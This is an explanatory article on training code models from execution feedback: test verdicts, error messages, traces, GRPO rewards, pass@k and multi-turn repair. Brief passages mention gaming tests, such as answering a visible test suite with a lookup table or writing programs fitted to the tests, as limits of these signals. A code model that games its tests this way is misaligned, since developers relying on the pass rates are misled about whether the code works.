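# Training code models by running code: test results, run-time feedback and execution traces, and the limits of these signals

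## What running a program can teach a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers make a code model by training such a network on large collections of programs. In execution-based training, a family of methods for improving code models, they also run code, very often code the model has just written, and use the results to adjust the model. These results are called execution feedback, and they range from a single pass or fail to a record of every variable after every line.

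Reinforcement learning from unit tests is now a standard step in improving a code model after its initial training, according to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends execution as the main training signal for writing code wherever a program can run and tests exist.

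### Why predicting code is not enough

The first and longest stage of training, pre-training, involves no execution at all. The model receives a file up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm then raises the probability of the token that the programmer typed. Take this short Python function:

```python
def median(xs):
    m = len(xs)//2
    return xs[m]
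```

A function meant to return the median of a list of numbers, the middle value once they are in order, might return whatever is at the middle position because its author forgot to sort the list. The text is nearly right. Adding one line, `xs = sorted(xs)`, would fix the function for every list of odd length, and a competent programmer could have written every token already there. Pre-training cannot account for how much the missing line matters, because it gives a token that decides whether a function works the same weight as a token in a comment.

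*CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between fitting the textual patterns of code and getting its behaviour right, since pre-training gives the model no direct supervision from tests or execution results. *CWM* (2025), the report on Meta's Code World Model, makes the same distinction between what code looks like and what it does.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI tested their model, Codex, on prompts that contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code than it did from clean prompts, even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the gap was wider for larger models. A good predictor of text should behave this way, because buggy code tends to follow buggy code.

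A model can learn something about how programs behave from text alone. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each example held a specification, made up of five pairs of starting and finishing grids, followed by a program that turned each start into its finish. The model was trained only to predict the next token, and the text never included the intermediate grids. After training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of unseen specifications. Jin and Rinard also trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, and these could partly recover the robot's position and direction midway through a program. To check that this information came from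 the model rather than from the classifiers' own training, they trained other classifiers on altered meanings for the same commands, and those did worse.

The model learned to write plausible programs well before it learned to write correct ones. Through the first half of training, about 10% of its programs were correct. By the three-quarter mark, its programs were varied and plausible, but only 25% worked. That share rose past 90% in the last quarter. The setting was favourable because these Karel programs had no loops or conditions, and each came with its inputs and outputs, so the training text already contained the results of execution. Most source files do not include such a record.

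### Tests, and a safe place to run them

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and checks the result. In Python it can be a single line, such as `assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 3`. Four tests of the faulty function gave these results.

| Input | Expected | Returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | pass |
| [3] | 3 | 3 | pass |
| [5, 1, 3] | 3 | 1 | fail |
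| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | fail |

The function passes two tests only because their lists were already in order. The last test fails separately because its list has an even length, so the median is the average of the two middle values, which the function doesn't compute. Adding the sort would therefore let the function pass only three of the four tests.

Comparing a model's program with a known good one is an unreliable way to judge it, because many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs with BLEU, a measure of textual overlap with a reference answer, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Tests avoid this problem by checking a program's results instead of its wording. But they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so a test suite can accept a wrong program or reject a right one.

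Programming contests have long guarded against one form of this by splitting the tests into public and private ones. The contestant, or the model, may see the results of the public tests while working, but the private tests only score the final answer. If a problem statement showed just the first two rows of the table, the faulty `median` would pass every public test, and only the private tests would reveal the fault. A model that saw all four rows could also pass the tests with a lookup table of four answers.

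Code written by a model and unknown code from the internet are both risky to run, so developers run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment (usually a container) that keeps the program away from the rest of the machine. Chen and colleagues wanted theirs to stop a program from altering the host, persisting on it, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. They ran programs under gVisor, which puts an emulated layer between a container and the host, and used firewall rules to block all network connections except those the experiment needed. A sandbox also needs a time limit, because a program stuck in a loop never returns a result.

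### Three signals from one run

Running `median([5, 1, 3])` against its test yields three kinds of execution feedback.

The smallest of these signals is the verdict, which is "fail" for the single test. For the whole suite, a developer can report it as a binary reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or as a pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests it passes. The faulty function earns a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 2/4, neither of which indicates where the fault is.

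The message is the text that the interpreter or the test program prints, here "expected 3, got 1". It gives the size and direction of the error, and usually the input that caused it. On an empty list, the same function would instead crash with the message "IndexError: list index out of range", which points to a case that none of the four tests covers.

The most detailed signal is the execution trace, a record of which lines ran, in order, and the values of the variables after each. For this run it is short:

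- on entry, xs = [5, 1, 3]
- after the first line, m = 1
- the function returns 1

Jiang and colleagues write a trace as a sequence of states, (S₀, S₁, …, S_final), in which each state lists every variable with its current value. *Debugging code world models* (2026) treats each executed statement as an action that turns one state into the next. The trace makes the bug easy to find. The value m = 1 is the right middle position for three items, but xs is still out of order when the function reads from it.

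An execution trace records what a program did but not what it should have done, so someone still has to supply the expected result to judge whether the program is correct. Because the trace only records what happened, it is as accurate for a broken program as for a working one, and a model can learn from both.

### From a signal to a change in the model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model after pre-training. The developer collects problems with good solutions and trains the model to reproduce each solution, token by token, when given the problem. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise log π_θ(y\*|x), where π_θ(y\*|x) is the probability that the model writes the reference solution y\* when given problem x. This doesn't require running the code, but test results are useful for choosing the examples. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 100 solutions to each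 candidate training problem and discarded the problem if none of them passed, because they considered such problems either ambiguous or too hard.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the reference solution. In its simplest form the trainer repeats three steps:

1. Sample N programs y₁, …, y_N from the model for a problem x. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
2. Run the tests on every program and turn each result into a reward R(x, yᵢ).
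3. Change the model's parameters so that programs with high rewards become likelier.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, and the third step moves θ in the direction

(1/N) Σᵢ R(x, yᵢ) ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ|x).

The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(yᵢ|x) is the change in parameters that would most increase the probability of program yᵢ, and the reward scales that change. With a binary reward, failed programs drop out of the sum, so the update amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own programs that passed. The faulty `median`, which omits the sort, would contribute nothing. With a pass-rate reward, it would contribute half as much as a correct program, and training would make it somewhat more likely. Practical methods subtract a baseline from the reward so that poor programs become less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for instance, computes its baseline from the other rollouts on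 the same problem. A verifier is anything that scores solutions during training, whether a set of tests, another model or an agent.

A serious objection to learning this way is that the reward carries little information. A 200-token solution gives supervised fine-tuning a target at all 200 positions, whereas a binary reward supplies a single bit for the whole program. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues on these grounds that supervised learning suits code better than reinforcement learning, and that richer rewards narrow the gap only with domain-specific engineering. The arithmetic is right, but the 200 targets all come from one person's way of writing the solution and contain nothing about the mistakes this particular model makes. The single bit depends on those mistakes because the model wrote the program being scored.

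In practice developers use both, one after the other. Meta's team took its Code World Model through pre-training, then mid-training (a stage that uses large amounts of specialised data), then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The three signals come in at different points in that sequence:

- **Verdicts** filter the examples for supervised fine-tuning, as with Codex, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning.
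- **Messages** mostly go into the text that the model reads. In reinforcement learning over several turns, the model writes a program, receives "expected 3, got 1", and tries again, while the reward still comes from a verdict. Meta's team also put such exchanges into mid-training, in the form of 3 million recorded sessions of an agent working in software projects.
- **Traces** belong mainly to mid-training, where they are text to predict. The same team recorded traces for more than 120 million Python functions.

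Jiang and colleagues used a reduced trace in reinforcement learning. They asked the model for the final value of each variable in programs that had failed their tests, and rewarded it for the fraction it got right. For the failed run of `median`, the full answer would be xs = [5, 1, 3] and m = 1.

### Measuring success with pass@k

A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. A program that passes only two of four tests counts as a failure.

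If a single sample passes with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so it has to come from data. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the share of possible choices that contain no correct program.

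Suppose a model writes five programs and two of them pass. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them consist of two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Putting the observed pass rate of 2/5 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because it amounts to drawing with replacement, which includes draws where the same failed program turns up twice. The estimator of Chen and colleagues is unbiased because any k of n independent samples are themselves k independent samples. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

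A high pass@100 can overstate how useful a model is, because someone needs the tests to pick out a working program from the hundred. For a programmer who accepts the first suggestion, pass@1 is the relevant measure.

### What the main benchmarks ask

Chen and colleagues applied pass@k, a metric from earlier work, to HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems in which the model completes a Python function from a description. Later benchmarks include other kinds of tasks.

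*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. For each function, the model either predicts what it returns on a given input, a task known as output prediction, or finds an input that produces a given output. Gu and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were far better than their base model at HumanEval, which tests writing functions, but no better at CRUXEval. This suggests that a model can get better at writing functions without getting better at working out what they do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends output prediction to longer runs and to the values of variables partway through.

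*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects new problems from programming contests and labels each with its release date, so researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The model has to write solutions, repair a failed program using the error feedback, predict a program's output, and work out a test's expected result from the problem statement alone.

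*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moves from single functions to whole software projects, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report or feature request along with the full codebase and must edit the code. The edited code has to pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and tests that already passed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents 500 of these tasks, which software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) requires larger changes, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, some of them private company code. Both benchmarks are common in research papers, but OpenAI no longer recommends either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*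 (2026) cites flawed tests and solutions that had appeared in models' training data, and recommends Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, after an audit led OpenAI to estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

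## Turning test results into a reward

A benchmark runs tests once to grade a finished model, whereas training runs them on hundreds of thousands of programs while the model is still changing. The trainer has to turn each program's results into a reward, a number that makes the model more or less likely to write that program again. The choice of reward matters most for programs that pass only some of their tests.

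### One update, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs only the tests and several attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues used a plain form of it to compare rewards, and each of their updates went like this:

1. The trainer picks 64 problems, and the model writes N = 16 programs for each, 1,024 in all. It samples with some randomness, so the 16 programs differ.
2. A sandbox runs every program on its problem's K tests and records s_k = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
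3. The trainer turns the results into a reward r, which is either binary or the pass rate (s₁ + … + s_K)/K.
4. Within each group of 16, the trainer converts rewards into advantages, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)
5. The trainer applies the update from the opening section with Aᵢ in place of the raw reward, so programs with negative advantages become less likely instead of merely dropping out.

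The updated model then writes new programs for the next update. In each run, Li and colleagues made 768 updates using a total of 786,432 programs.

Many trainers save effort by using each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the programs. GRPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the program's new probability to its old one, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Li and colleagues used each batch only once, which keeps the ratio at 1, so neither the ratio nor the band affects their comparison.

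Suppose a group has four programs and only the first passes every test. The binary rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are about 1.73 for the program that passed and −0.58 for each of the others. A rarer success has a larger advantage, about 3.87 for one pass in a group of 16.

Now suppose the trainer uses pass rates, and the four programs score 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and the advantages are about 0.78, 0.47, 0.47 and −1.72. The two programs that score 0.9 are wrong but have positive advantages, so the update makes the model more likely to write them again. That may be useful if each needs only a small fix, but if they share a bad approach that happens to pass most of the tests, the update reinforces that approach.

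Dividing by σ also removes information about how much the rewards differed. Pass rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), a method similar to GRPO, skips the division and subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group, so it would give the 0.6 program an advantage of only 0.1.

### From CodeRL to GRPO

Early systems used rewards that distinguished more outcomes than pass and fail. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a program −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. As a baseline, they subtracted the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. They also trained a critic, a smaller network that predicts which of the four outcomes a program will have, and used its estimate at each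 token to weight that token's part of the update.

The baseline mattered a great deal. The variant without one did worst of those tested, because it penalised every incorrect program, including those that improved on the model's usual attempt. On the first attempt, the full system, built on a model with 770 million parameters, solved 2.69% of the test problems in APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. GPT-J, which is about eight times larger and had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, solved 1.82%.

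Two systems from 2023 changed different parts of this method. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced PPOCoder, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model. Its reward, given at the end of the program, combined compiler feedback and correctness with a score for structural similarity to working code. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) objected that CodeRL learned from programs collected in advance, and had their model write new ones throughout training. They also added a pass-rate reward, −0.3 + 1.3 × the fraction of tests passed. The faulty `median` from the opening section, which passes two of its four tests, would receive 0.35.

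GRPO needs no critic because it uses the rewards of the other programs in the group as the baseline. The reward has become simpler too. According to *RLPF* (2026), reinforcement learning for code still mostly aims to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and speed is left for evaluation afterwards. The tasks, however, have grown. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports training software engineering agents on batches of 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each, where the agent can take up to 200 turns before its work is scored by the tests.

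### When no program passes

When every program in the group gets the same binary reward, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

On hard problems, every program in a group often fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that 16 samples include at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, the trainer generates and tests 16 programs but gets no update. Very easy problems waste computation in the same way. At a 99% solve rate, all 16 programs pass in about 85% of groups.

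Taking 64 rollouts per task raises the chance of at least one success to about 47% for a task the model solves 1% of the time. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the same batch size as Li and colleagues, 1,024 rollouts, but on a quarter as many tasks. Its developers also tried each task 16 times beforehand and removed those that every attempt solved. The hard problems, where the model has most to learn, still need a lot of compute.

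Partial credit can distinguish between programs that all fail under a binary reward. Four programs with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 all receive a binary reward of 0, but pass-rate rewards give them advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Several training systems have used pass rates for this reason, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) proposes dense rewards based on partial success.

### Does partial credit help?

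Li and colleagues made the comparison directly by changing the reward and keeping the other settings constant. They trained on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, which is drawn from the practice site LeetCode, and tested on 403 others. They trained three models with GRPO and also trained one of the three with RLOO. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass-rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass-rate |
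|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass-rate rewards gave no dependable benefit. On the first model, they led early in training under GRPO, but the lead faded. That model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems with either reward, with different outcomes on only 97 of the 3,521. The binary reward was ahead at pass@16 in all four comparisons, though a gap of two percentage points is only about eight test problems. These results therefore give more reason to doubt that pass-rate rewards help than to think they do harm.

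Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of programs scored strictly between 0 and 1. The signal was dense, so a lack of variety in the scores was not the cause. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction in which the signal pushed the model.

They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and found 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test, but which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could solve. One small update from the 16 failed programs barely changed how likely the model was to produce the correct solution. When they added a reworded version of the correct solution to the group, the update made the correct solution clearly more likely with either reward.

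Repeating the update with one program at a time showed that some programs in a group made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled. One problem asked for a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the entries into a single enormous integer and then divided by each entry, which passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used a more promising method but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Pass-rate rewards favoured the first program, although the second was closer to a correct solution.

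To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution. It classed a program as helpful if a small patch might fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow or was fitted to the tests. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one. This result fits the near-zero updates well, but it is weaker evidence than the training results because it relies on a model's judgement and compares programs with only one correct solution when a problem may have several.

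Two adjusted rewards did no better. The first gave harder tests more weight, and the model reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The second used pass rates for the first 256 updates and binary rewards for the other 512, and the model reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as with binary rewards throughout. These results are compatible with the recommendation in Masud and colleagues' survey that denser signals can supplement the final test outcome, but the outcome should remain the main signal.

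### Which part of the program to blame

GRPO applies one advantage to the whole program. If a 40-line program fails because of one wrong comparison, the update penalizes all 40 lines equally. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Much of the misplaced penalty evens out over many samples, because the correct lines also appear in programs that pass.

CodeRL's critic was one attempt to solve this problem. RLTF used error messages instead. It penalized only the line that raised the error for an out-of-range index, but the whole program for a timeout. This works if the program crashes, but the faulty `median` returns 1 for [5, 1, 3] without any error, so there is no line number to use.

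Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. They traced syntax errors and problems found by a linter (a program that checks code without running it) to particular tokens, but had to spread test results evenly over the code. Their model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. They did not test the method without its token-level part, so the improvement may have come from the rest of the training.

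Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, used execution traces to find the fault. Their method compares the model's program with a reference solution as both run:

1. A second language model, the debugger, reads the reference solution and lists constraints on a suitable program, such as which data structures it may use. These go into the prompt as hints.
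2. The trainer sorts the resulting programs. About 8% fail to compile or crash, and the advantage goes to the location in the error message. About 12% break a constraint or differ too much in structure from the reference, and 45% are correct. For both of these groups the advantage is spread evenly.
3. The remaining 35% run to the end but fail a test. The trainer runs each of them alongside the reference on the first failing input and records the state after every step.
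4. With the debugger's help, it finds the earliest step at which the states differ, k\* = min{k : S_k ≠ S_k^ref}. The whole advantage goes to the tokens for that step, and all the others get zero.

In one example, a program had to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. It used `>=` instead of `>`, so for [1, 3, 3, 5] it returned 4 rather than 3. The two runs first diverged when the program compared the two 3s, and the penalty went to the code containing that comparison.

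Kumar and colleagues trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters. It scored 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% with ordinary GRPO, but training took 18% longer. Choosing the right step seems to matter, because sending the advantage to a random step gave only 79.6% and 67.1%. However, the 3.1-point gain on HumanEval is about five problems, and the results have no error bars.

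The method also depends heavily on its debugger, and with a poor one it loses its benefit over ordinary GRPO. Kumar and colleagues argue that the method does not simply copy the debugger's skill, because a model trained with a weak debugger scored 78.9% on HumanEval, while the debugger itself scored 70.7%. But that score is no better than ordinary GRPO's, and the same model's 66.1% on MBPP is worse than GRPO's.

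Every training problem also needs a reference solution. Any program that breaks a constraint gets zero reward, so a correct program with an unexpected design can receive no reward. Kumar and colleagues consider this rare in their data, but it could be more of a problem for larger programs, which have many possible designs.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a similar check on agents that fix issues in software projects. Its full method, which assigns credit to individual tokens, solved 43.0% of 270 held-out issues on the first attempt. Spreading a matched amount of credit evenly gave 41.5%, and shuffling it gave 40.0%. Choosing which tokens get credit therefore appears to add 1.5 to 3 points, a useful gain but much smaller than the gap between a weak starting model and a strong one.

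### New abilities or better odds

GRPO can reinforce only what the model has already written, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable. A rise in pass@1 is consistent with either explanation.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many more attempts to test whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve or only improves its odds of solving them. They reasoned that if the starting model can solve the same problems in a few hundred tries, training has only improved its odds. This method suits code better than mathematics, because a model may guess a numerical answer but will hardly ever pass a full set of tests by luck.

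For code, Yue and colleagues compared a model trained on 12,000 programming problems with the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from, and DeepCoder-14B, a stronger model, with its own starting point. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the starting models caught up and passed them as k grew. In one range of LiveCodeBench problems that the paper lists individually, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20. Both solved the same 19, so the trained model solved one problem that the starting model had not, and missed four that it had.

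The narrowing was visible during training in their mathematics runs. Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any program some tiny probability, so with unlimited samples the starting model would eventually solve everything. Yue and colleagues accept this and judge models by what they can solve within a practical number of samples, up to about a thousand. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 256 tries rises from 2.5% to 92%. Someone using the model would reasonably call that a new ability, even if the correct program was already possible before training.

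The published pass@k curves are also less reliable than they look. Yang (2026) notes in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang retested nine public models at their usual token limits. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, by a narrow margin, and that crossing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

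Token limits can also change the result, because the starting models often write longer answers and get cut off. On 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions of the two benchmarks, two trained models beat their starting model at k = 1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the results did not support the starting model overtaking them at larger k. With a limit of 2,000, both were worse at every k up to 64.

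But some crossings are real. On 1,060 competition mathematics problems with a generous token limit, Yang confirmed them for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but not for two with 7 billion. In separate controlled runs, four GRPO-trained models fell behind their starting model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. Yang traced the confirmed losses to the 2–3% of solvable problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer, while many other hard problems had become several times easier. This explanation may not carry over from mathematics to programs, but it shows how training can extend a model's range on some problems and shrink it on others.

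The most direct reply on code is *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which uses families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model fails in every one of many attempts. Reward stayed near zero for much of training, then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues note that this training began with pass-rate rewards and later switched to binary ones. The same schedule gained nothing in their own experiments, where the model could already solve many of the problems. Partial credit may help most when the model never fully solves a problem, provided that passing more tests is a step towards a solution.

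The model that reinforcement learning starts from could also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pre-trained model raised both. Yue and colleagues also skipped fine-tuning in their mathematics runs and still found that the range of problems the model could solve narrowed. But in many of their comparisons, the pre-trained model overtook the reinforcement-learned one only at a k in the tens or hundreds, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the narrowing.

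The same caution applies to recent results on software agents. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised the fine-tuned model's pass@1 from 35.2% to 39.6% and its pass@8 from 51.1% to 56.7%. At small k, training therefore improved reliability without narrowing the range of problems the model could solve, but eight attempts are too few to answer Yue and colleagues' argument.

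Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training over several turns, with feedback between attempts, might extend a model's range. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports this for tasks in which an agent must combine several tool calls. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found gains on code. With up to ten turns per problem, their 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 48.3% to 59.0%.

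With only a quarter of the turns, though, the trained model did worse than the starting model, at 29.2% against 34.0%. Zhu and colleagues also gave both models the same half-finished attempts and compared the programs they wrote next. The trained model wrote the better program in only 46.8% of cases overall, but in 67.3% of cases just after a mistake. Much of what it had learned was how to recover from errors, which helps only if it has turns left.

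## Learning to use interpreter feedback over several turns

The rewards described so far reflect a program's failure but don't show the model the error message. In multi-turn training, the model writes a program, a sandbox runs it, and the model receives the result as text, including any error message, before writing a new version.

*Beyond Binary* represents the information available to the model at turn t as s_t = (x, y₁, o₁, …, y_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where x is the problem, each y is an earlier program and each o is the output from running it. The loop stops when a program passes the tests or after T turns. With T = 1, the model writes a single program.

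### One repair of the median function

Suppose the only public test of `median` is the list [5, 1, 3]. The faulty function returns 1, so the sandbox sends back "expected 3, got 1". The model now has the problem, its own program and this message in front of it, and it adds the missing line:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    m = len(xs)//2
    return xs[m]
```

This version passes the public test, and the loop ends. The function is still wrong for lists of even length and would fail a private test on [1, 2, 3, 4].

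The repair leaves the model's weights (its parameters) unchanged. The message was added only to its context, the text it reads before it writes, so in a new conversation the same model may leave out the sort again. To make a lasting change, a trainer must turn the result into a reward and use it to update the weights. The update can make a good repair more likely whenever the model reads a similar message. Models can use feedback in their context to some extent without special training, and the early work in 2023 relied on that.

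### The first interactive interpreters

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built *InterCode*, a benchmark for using interpreter feedback over several turns, but did not train any models. Its tasks use Bash (the Unix command language), the database language SQL, and Python. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the SQL questions correctly with a single query and 73.7% with up to ten.

Much of that jump came from exploration and repeated attempts rather than repair. Models used the extra turns to find out what the database contained, which they couldn't do with a single query. The loop also stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so a model with ten turns had ten chances to be right. On Bash tasks, GPT-4's gain was smaller, from 34.0% to 48.5%. Progress levelled off in later turns, when models often repeated commands they had already tried.

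In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) also kept the model's weights fixed. They put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt, had the model explain its own code, and showed it test results when available. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, but by only 2–3% on SQL questions without them. Self-debugging could also match or beat baselines that sampled more than ten times as many programs.

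### Repair or a fresh attempt

A repair takes at least one more call to the model, and the same call could have produced a new program from scratch. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by counting every program the model wrote, whether first draft or repair, and comparing the success rate with pass@k for the same number of independent programs.

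When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts for each APPS contest problem and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times its rate with 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 independent programs. The best settings gave gains of about 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, but repair often gave no gain when the models could generate only a few programs. Repair worked better when most of the programs were varied first drafts, since one of them was then more likely to be nearly right.

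This contradicts the self-debugging results less than it seems to. In the SQL experiments of Chen, Lin and colleagues, the baseline's final answer was chosen from its samples without any tests. Olausson and colleagues assumed access to the full test suite, so one correct sample was enough, and extra samples were much more valuable.

They suspected that the model had trouble diagnosing faults. A message such as "expected 3, got 1" shows that something is wrong, but the model still has to work out why. When human programmers explained the faults to GPT-4, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

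### Training on recorded repairs

Models may get better at repairing code if they are trained on examples. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCodeInterpreter*, fine-tuned models on 68,000 multi-turn conversations. For most of these, GPT-3.5 wrote a program, the researchers ran it, and GPT-4 revised it using the output, for up to three rounds. They also had GPT-4 write 500 deliberately faulty programs and then correct them.

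Their 6.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.1% on HumanEval and MBPP at the first attempt and 81.9% after one round of execution feedback. But DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned version of the same starting model, which did not have this training, improved almost as much, from 73.5% to 80.2%. The new data looked more useful at 33 billion parameters, where their model gained 4.2 points from feedback and DeepSeek's gained 2.0. At both sizes, the feedback came from the same evaluation that scored the final answer, so the gains are probably larger than private tests would show.

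Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, extended the idea beyond programming problems. Their method, CodeAct, has an agent act by writing Python instead of filling in a fixed format for each tool call. One piece of code can then call several tools, loop over their results and store values for later. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models tested. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with plain-text commands.

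Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 recorded interactions, favouring those in which the agent corrected an earlier error. On the same 82 tasks, the model built on Mistral solved 12.2%, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version solved none. The model built on Llama 2 still solved none.

### Reinforcement learning with public and private tests

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLEF*, trained the loop itself with reinforcement learning. One rollout of their method, reinforcement learning with execution feedback, goes as follows:

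1. The model reads a contest problem and writes a Python program.
2. A sandbox runs the public tests. If any fail, it adds the inputs to the dialogue, with either the expected and actual outputs or the error message, and the model tries again.
3. The dialogue ends when a program passes the public tests or after the third attempt.
4. The sandbox runs the final program on all the tests, including the private ones. The reward is 1 if it passes every test and −1 otherwise. A response without valid code costs 0.2, and a further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
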